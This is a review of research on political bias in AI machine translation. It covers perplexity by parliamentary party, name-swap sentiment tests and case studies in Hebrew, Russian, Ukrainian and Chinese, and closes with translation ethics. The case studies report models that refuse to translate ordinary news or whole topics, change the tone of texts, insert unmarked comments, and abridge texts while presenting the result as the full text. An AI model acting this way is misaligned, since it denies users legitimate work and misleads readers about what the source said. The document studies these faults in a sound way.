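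$$\text{PPL}(t) = P(t)^{-1/L}$$

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The study covers the five models from the translation study, each before and after instruction tuning, making ten in total. In addition to 21-EuroParl, it uses debates from national parliaments since 2022 and party programmes since 2018, for a total of 37 languages. Measuring perplexity doesn't require a reference translation, so the researchers could include countries whose debates nobody has translated.

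They then compared perplexity with the Borda scores from the translation study, using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on ranks. The next table shows this comparison for Llama 3.1 70B. The perplexities come from the model before instruction tuning, and the translations come from the instruction-tuned version.

| Group | Perplexity | Rank, most predictable first | Rank on COMET, best translated first | Squared difference |
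|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 17.7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| EPP | 17.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EFD | 17.9 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| NGL | 19.7 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| ALDE | 20.6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| EFA | 21.0 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| ECR | 21.6 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Non-attached | 21.7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 40, so the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{8 \times (8^2 - 1)} \approx 0.52$$

The paper reports the correlation as −0.52 because high perplexity goes with low translation scores. NGL fits this relationship worst, since its translations scored lowest even though its texts were more predictable than those of four other groups. Removing NGL, one of the eight groups, would raise the correlation between predictability and translation scores from 0.52 to 0.71.

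The strength of the link varied by model, with correlations from −0.26 to −0.88 across both translation measures. With only eight groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Six of the 20 correlations met that threshold, all from the Qwen models.

The correlations were stronger, from −0.52 to −0.95, when the researchers gave the model the source sentence before measuring its perplexity on the human translation. This comparison is partly circular because BLEU measures how much of the human's wording the model reproduced, and this form of perplexity is based on the probability the model assigned to that wording. If human translators translated one party's speeches more freely, both results would be worse for that party even if the model's translations were faultless.

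### What the correlation suggests about pretraining

Lerner and Yvon argue that the differences between parties arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, and that instruction tuning hardly affects them. Their main evidence is that tuning barely changed which parties' texts were most predictable. The correlation between the perplexities before and after tuning was at least 0.97 for every model.

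The gaps can change in size even when the correlation is this high. Gemma's perplexity was 24% higher for the non-attached than for S&D before tuning and 34% higher afterwards. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gap barely changed, from 23% to 24%.

The researchers also didn't score translations from the models before tuning, so they can't show that the gap in translation quality already existed. Pretraining is still a plausible source, because sentences that resemble a lot of the pretraining text should be easier to predict and translate, and tuning on a much smaller set of examples may not change that.

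Their standard of fairness is harder to accept because it requires every party's texts to be equally predictable to a model, and some politicians repeat stock phrases more than others. Even a perfect language model would assign higher perplexity to the more original speakers, because their words are harder to predict. Unequal perplexity is therefore a reason to check whether a model handles some parties' texts worse, but it doesn't prove that it does.

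Evidence from other texts suggests that models mainly do worse on those of the nationalist right. The researchers sorted party programmes in ten languages into five political families. After matching the texts for length, because models need fewer bits per character to predict longer ones, they ranked the families by predictability, from 4 points for the most predictable to 0 for the least. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical right parties 0.4 to 0.8. Parties to the left of the social democrats averaged 1.5 to 2.2, close to the 2 points that equal treatment would give, although the far left did poorly in translation.

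A more detailed analysis of Portugal had similar results. In every model, the programme of the far-right party Chega was the hardest to predict. The paper says that the radical Left Bloc also had the highest figures, but it never does in the published table, and its parliamentary speeches fall in the middle of the nine parties. The speeches of the Portuguese Communists, who are also on the far left, were among the easiest to predict.

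The French companion paper, *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*, reports the same figures but concludes more cautiously that social democrats fare slightly better than the far right, and that models also handle texts from the radical left and the centre poorly. The centre fits poorly with the link to translation, because the liberal ALDE's texts were fairly hard to predict but had some of the best translation scores.

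### The same sentence with another name

The parliamentary studies compare different sentences, so they can't fully separate the effect of a party from the effect of how its members talk. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) avoided this problem by keeping each sentence the same and changing only the politician's name. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news coverage, such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". Seven models then labelled the sentiment towards the politician as positive, neutral or negative in six languages, which produced nearly 25 million labels.

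If the names made no difference, all 1,319 versions of a sentence would get the same label. The researchers measured departures from this with entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of names that get label $k$, the inconsistency of one sentence is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when every name gets the same label and 1 when half the names get one label and half another. (These values assume a base-2 logarithm; the study doesn't give the base.) The average entropy was above zero for every model in every language. Entropy doesn't show which names get more positive labels, so the researchers also compared the average sentiment for politicians from different parts of the political spectrum.

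The models gave more positive labels to politicians from the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those on the right and far right. The pattern was clearer in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and clearer in larger models than in smaller ones. Aya Expanse 32B, however, also showed strong differences in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that its developers' heavy use of translated training data may have carried the associations over from English.

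Ratings don't change steadily from left to right in every model. Llama 3 70B rated far-left politicians significantly lower than other left-wing ones in French, English and Spanish. In Arabic, GPT-4o-mini rated the far right more favourably than the right. The comparison between languages is less certain for GPT-4o-mini because its published significance tests for English and Chinese are identical to four decimal places, which is almost certainly a copying error.

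Some of the variation may also come from reasonable readings of the sentences. The politicians sampled included Hitler, whose average sentiment was by far the lowest at −0.81, compared with −0.28 for Marine Le Pen and −0.23 for Donald Trump. One sentence that passed the study's checks says somebody recommended that Mussolini and Hitler "develop closer ties", and replacing Mussolini with a modern democrat changes what the sentence implies about the person. Most of the sentences were probably less sensitive to the name, since the researchers had removed those that mentioned a specific office or event.

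The best evidence that the politicians' reputations matter comes from a control experiment in which the researchers replaced each real name with an invented one that suited the same country, birth year and gender. Most of the political pattern disappeared, and the labels became more consistent and usually slightly more accurate. Small differences remained between names, with women's scoring 0.03 above average, men's 0.01 below, and Russian and other non-Western names tending to score lower. Gender could account for a little of the original result, since about 90% of the far-right politicians were men.

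The models therefore treat some politicians differently even when the rest of the text is the same. But the experiment tested sentiment labelling, so it doesn't show that a model would soften or sharpen a sentence in translation because of the name in it. The result matters more directly for evaluators who use such models as judges. A judge that compares the tone of translated speeches could rate the same attack as harsher when it concerns Le Pen than when it concerns a centrist.

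Hiding the names from the judge should reduce this problem. CEA-List, the researchers' institute, reports in its summary *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models* that anonymising politicians halved the bias without hurting performance. An evaluator who hides the names would need a separate check for translations that put the wrong name in an accusation.

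## Case studies of translating texts about conflicts

Averages over thousands of speeches can hide changes to individual words, and in war reporting one word is often enough to show which side a writer is on. A few researchers have therefore looked closely at particular texts. Their case studies can show how a translation changes a text, but not how often such changes happen.

### Loaded terms in Hebrew and English

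*Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 translated politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English. It examined terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank.

ChatGPT-4 moderated the wording towards the left when translating from Hebrew into English, but showed a right-leaning bias when translating from English into Hebrew. A hypothetical example of the leftward shift is translating the Hebrew word for "terrorist" as "militant", while the rightward shift would be translating "militant" into the Hebrew word for "terrorist". Claude and Gemini stayed closer to the source.

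The results make more sense if ChatGPT-4 drifted towards the usual vocabulary of the language it was translating into. A fixed political preference should shift the wording the same way in both directions of translation. Many English-language news organisations avoid calling people terrorists in their own voice, while Hebrew media use the equivalent word freely. Levit and colleagues also consider whether the smaller amount of Hebrew training text plays a part.

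Back-translation can miss such opposite leanings. If "Judea and Samaria" becomes "the West Bank" in English and then "Judea and Samaria" again in Hebrew, the final Hebrew text matches the original. English readers would still see a settler leader using a name that he deliberately avoids.

Newer versions have replaced all three models. Later studies of other languages had mixed results. Skórski found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept most of the moral content of English posts when translating them into Polish, but none of the twelve models that Shafiabadi and Yvon tested reliably preserved an author's stance. Neither result shows how a current model would translate "Judea and Samaria".

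### One statement in Russian and Ukrainian

In May 2019, days after Volodymyr Zelensky became president of Ukraine, a group of civil society organisations published a list of "red lines" he should not cross, including separate talks with Russia and delays in joining NATO. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a link to the English version and held one conversation about it in Russian and one in Ukrainian. In each, he asked it to translate the text, then analyse it politically, then explain who the signatories were and whose interests they represented.

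Smirnov's main finding is that ChatGPT's analyses of the statement differed between Russian and Ukrainian. In Russian, ChatGPT called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision". In Ukrainian, it called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" and described the statement as restraining power from below. Smirnov concludes that the prompt language alone can change a model's ideological orientation.

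Smirnov acknowledges that some of the difference may be chance, since there was only one conversation in each language. The Ukrainian answers were also harsher than the quoted labels suggest. They included claims that the signatories didn't represent the whole people and that the statement used the language of an ultimatum.

Smirnov didn't compare the two translations, but he published both conversations in full. The table gives four passages from the translations, put into English.

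| Subject | Russian version | Ukrainian version |
|---|---|---|
| The president's first decisions | Show a complete lack of understanding of the threats | Show, "in our opinion", a lack of understanding of the threats |
| People he plans to appoint | Members of former president Viktor Yanukovych's regime | People from the circle of the former regime |
| Their business ties | Share business interests with Zelensky | Have business interests |
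| Consequences for society | Will inevitably be negative and could be devastating | May be negative |

The Ukrainian version is milder in all four. The third change is probably the most serious, because the Russian accusation that the president is appointing his business associates becomes, in Ukrainian, a remark that some appointees have business interests. ChatGPT left the details out in Ukrainian, unless it invented them in Russian. A stance label wouldn't reveal this, since both versions oppose the president's decisions.

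The Russian version has faults too. It omits a red line about reducing dialogue with European partners, and halfway through it switches from "we" to the third person for the signatories. Smirnov had asked for a translation, but ChatGPT abridged both versions, though it introduced them as the main text or main content and offered a fuller version.

These differences may have affected the analyses. In Russian, ChatGPT cited the phrases "devastating consequences" and "complete lack of understanding" as evidence that the statement was meant to mobilise people, but its Ukrainian translation contained neither phrase. The model may also have retrieved different parts of the web page in the two conversations, because Smirnov supplied a link rather than the text. A better test would include the full statement in the prompt, repeat each translation many times, and request the analysis in a new conversation.

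Smirnov raises the possibility that ChatGPT was adapting appropriately to what Russian and Ukrainian readers expect. That is a reasonable defence of an analysis, because an analysis has to explain a document to its readers, but it is a weak defence of a translation that drops an accusation.

*Friend or Foe?* (2026), a later study of open models and Russian disinformation, describes language as an "ideological switch". It too examines how models respond to political claims, not how they translate them.

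### News that loses its tone or gains a comment

The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, tested language models as a replacement for older translation software. In *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"*, Kalev Leetaru reports that the models repeatedly refused to translate mainstream news articles, changed the tone of others, and inserted their own comments.

The post is undated but probably comes from the late summer of 2023, since it appears on the project's blog near tests of ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and an item on the coup in Niger. Leetaru doesn't say which models produced the faults or how often each one occurred. His account is most useful as a list of faults to test for in current models.

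Some changes in tone were small. A model might replace "Bidenomics" with "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on the president sound neutral. Other changes reversed the message, as when models turned Kremlin statements into praise for the Ukrainian government and condemnation of Putin.

To illustrate the added comments, Leetaru imagines a Russian official saying that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. A model might translate this and add, without marking the addition, that the claim is false and serves to justify an unprovoked invasion. An analyst reading the English would think that the Russian government had admitted to lying. An unmarked comment like this is worse than a disclaimer at the end of a translation, which a reader can usually recognise and delete.

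Software could catch many such additions by matching each output sentence to a source sentence and flagging any without a match. It wouldn't catch the change to "Bidenomics", because that change doesn't add a sentence.

A follow-up post, *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, reports that models refused some subjects far more often than others. The subjects refused more often included Islam and other non-Western religions, indigenous peoples, women's issues, LGBTQ+ issues and discrimination. The post gives no figures, but uneven refusals can skew a large collection of translated news. Suppose 100 of 1,000 articles concern discrimination, and a model refuses 30% of those and 1% of the rest. Discrimination then makes up 7.3% of the translated articles instead of 10%, and someone who saw only the translations would underestimate how much coverage it received.

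Refusals can also depend on which side of a conflict an article supports. In *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, Sharkey (2025) asked DeepSeek's online chatbot in April 2025 to translate two articles about the war in Ukraine into Chinese. It translated the one that blamed the war on NATO's expansion but declined the strongly pro-NATO one. The chatbot also produced a competent English translation of a poem by the Taiwanese writer Tseng Kuei-hai that ends by calling on Taiwan to embrace democracy, but within seconds it replaced the translation with a standard refusal.

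These are single examples, and the two articles differed in more than their politics. But they complicate the finding that DeepSeek-R1 translated nearly 2,000 censored articles without visible censorship. That finding came from a downloaded copy of R1, while Sharkey used a different DeepSeek model on the company's website. A finished translation was deleted, which suggests that separate software on the website was checking the output.

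Researchers who study wars often use machine translation to follow events abroad but rarely evaluate its quality, according to Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) in *The Devil is in the Details*. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war in Ukraine, did evaluate translation quality, but found no ready-made test for translating Chinese war reporting into English. Two native speakers of Chinese therefore rated three older translation systems on ten articles from the state news agency Xinhua. Ten articles are too few to show whether a good system softens one side's claims, though they are enough to reject a bad one.

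### A recipe in the enemy's language

A translation request can be political even when the text is harmless. In a September 2026 experiment reported in *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. For example, a request in Ukrainian might introduce borscht as a Ukrainian dish and ask for the recipe in the aggressor's language.

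The researchers wrote the requests in English and 16 other languages, and used both national dishes and an ordinary pancake recipe. The recipes themselves were always in English. This produced 196 different requests, which they sent to each model ten times:

$$196 \times 8 \times 10 = 15{,}680$$

A careful translator would ask which language the user meant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked most often, but models frequently picked a language without asking. Apart from English, they chose Russian most often for almost every combination of model and framing word. All eight models chose Russian for at least some requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani. All eight also chose Arabic for at least some requests in Hebrew, Spanish for some in Portuguese and Lao for some in Thai.

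Claude made only 11 pairings of prompt and target language, GPT-5 made 25, and the four Chinese models made 35 to 42 each. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite made 39, so whether a developer is American or Chinese doesn't fully explain the difference. Kimi K3, Mistral Large, DeepSeek v4 Flash and GLM-5 explained their choices most often, usually by referring to a war, an occupation or colonial rule. Qwen 3.7 Plus seldom gave a reason, so users were less likely to notice that it had made a political judgement.

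The choice of languages helps explain why Russian came first. Besides Russian itself, four of the 16 are languages of former Soviet countries, so Russian was an obvious guess. But Mistral also chose Russian as the aggressor's language for requests in Spanish and Portuguese. It may have learned to link the two from recent news, in which "aggressor" often refers to Russia.

The count of 15,680 responses also overstates the size of the experiment. The researchers used a setting that nearly eliminates random variation, so the ten repeats of each request probably added little. They present the patterns as exploratory and report no significance tests. They also warn that choosing a language doesn't mean endorsing a political position.

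Gorovaia and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about using language models for translation near conflicts. Their results support this when the instruction is ambiguous, for example if an aid worker asks for a notice "in the language of the other side". A newsroom can avoid this ambiguity by naming the target language. The results don't show whether models translate accurately, because the researchers recorded which language each model chose but didn't compare the translated recipes with the originals.

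Smirnov's experiment compared the framing of the analyses, and the source was English both times. Gorovaia and colleagues also cite it as evidence that a translation's framing depends on whether the source is Russian or Ukrainian, which it did not test.

### Whether fidelity is always right

All of these examples look like faults if a translator's only duty is to reproduce the source, but translation scholars disagree about whether it is. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the main positions. One requires the translator to represent the original's meaning and form precisely in all circumstances. Another puts the client's instructions first, even if they call for changes to the text. The third treats translation as a way to challenge social and political inequality, which can mean refusing the job.

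Suppose a militia has written a leaflet urging its supporters to burn a village. If a prosecutor needs every threat translated without softening, all three approaches could support translating it that way. If the militia wants the leaflet translated to recruit fighters abroad, strict fidelity and service to the client still favour translating it, but a translator who also owes something to the villagers has a strong reason to refuse. The text is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the text can't be right for both.

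*ETHICA-MT* tests how models handle such conflicts. Asscher and colleagues built scenarios in six languages in which different approaches to translation ethics call for different translations. By default, current models mostly favoured representing the source faithfully. When the researchers specified another approach, models varied in how well they could prioritise it over the others.

This default suggests that current models don't normally do the dramatic rewriting Leetaru described. It doesn't guarantee an accurate translation of every loaded term, though. A model that defaults to fidelity may still write "militant" because that is the usual word in English news.

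Human translators seem to behave similarly. Bánhegyi (2025), in *Conclusions regarding translator behaviour*, found that translators of political newspaper articles mainly tried to satisfy their clients and reproduced the articles' bias uncritically. He thinks this reflects badly on the profession. Someone who believes in strict fidelity would say that translators should reproduce an article's bias. *The Translator in the AI Era* (2025), an essay on the website of the translation scholar Mona Baker, is closer to Bánhegyi's view and calls the translator an "ethical reader" and an activist.

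Fidelity can also be hard to define. MultiLingual's *Translating War* discusses an Arabic report that describes Israel's army as facing a *ḥarb ʿiṣābāt*. The literal translation, "gang war", makes the Palestinian fighters sound like criminals. The article argues that "guerrilla war" takes a position too, since "guerrilla" often suggests illegitimacy in English. The two translations are less evenly balanced than the article implies, because "guerrilla war" is the ordinary meaning of the Arabic phrase and "gang war" would be a mistranslation. Still, the correct term may have different connotations in English than the original has in Arabic.

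Scholars also disagree about which duties should take priority when they conflict. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, cite the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman, who holds that general moral principles must override a profession's ethics because a profession serves only part of society. On this view, a translator's duty to the author ends where it would help someone commit a massacre. They also quote the medical ethicist Benjamin Freedman, who ranks professional values higher. This position resembles the argument for defence lawyers, who serve even guilty clients because the legal system depends on it.

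Asscher and Musolesi propose examining four things together: the model's professional ethics, its general ethics, how it ranks the two, and the situation. Evaluators could keep a text fixed and vary the situation slightly, such as who requests a translation of the militia's leaflet, to see when the model stops translating faithfully. Carpuat and colleagues suggest putting ethical rules developed for translation ahead of general rules for AI. That would help prosecutors and newsrooms, whose legitimate work often involves texts that a general safety rule would restrict.

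A translator's duty to others is a stronger argument for openly refusing a text than for secretly changing it. A client who receives a refusal knows that the text has not been translated and can look for another translator. If the translator quietly changes "burn the village" to "resist the village", a prosecutor may drop a charge, and the villagers may not learn of the threat. Approaches that put social justice first can also support rewording a text, but the translator would need to know who will read it and why. A model given one sentence and the name of a language usually lacks this information.

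A model's choices also affect far more people than one translator's. If a human translator refuses an article, another may accept it, and differences in judgement among translators limit the influence of any one of them. A popular model can apply the same judgement to millions of texts, following rules its developer may have chosen. This supports translating faithfully by default and making any exceptions visible to users.

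Users may also want a translation that isn't faithful. Sharkey asked models to translate in line with particular ideologies, for example to produce a feminist version of a German short story. GPT-4 refused 14 of 33 such requests in 2023, and GPT-4o refused 2 of 41 in 2025. Scoring the results for fidelity would penalise a model for doing what the user asked, so evaluators need to know what a translation is for before judging it.

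Asscher and colleagues report that both people and automatic methods find it difficult to tell which principle a model followed. The words "guerrilla war", for example, could come from an accurate reading of the Arabic, a newspaper's house style or sympathy with one side.
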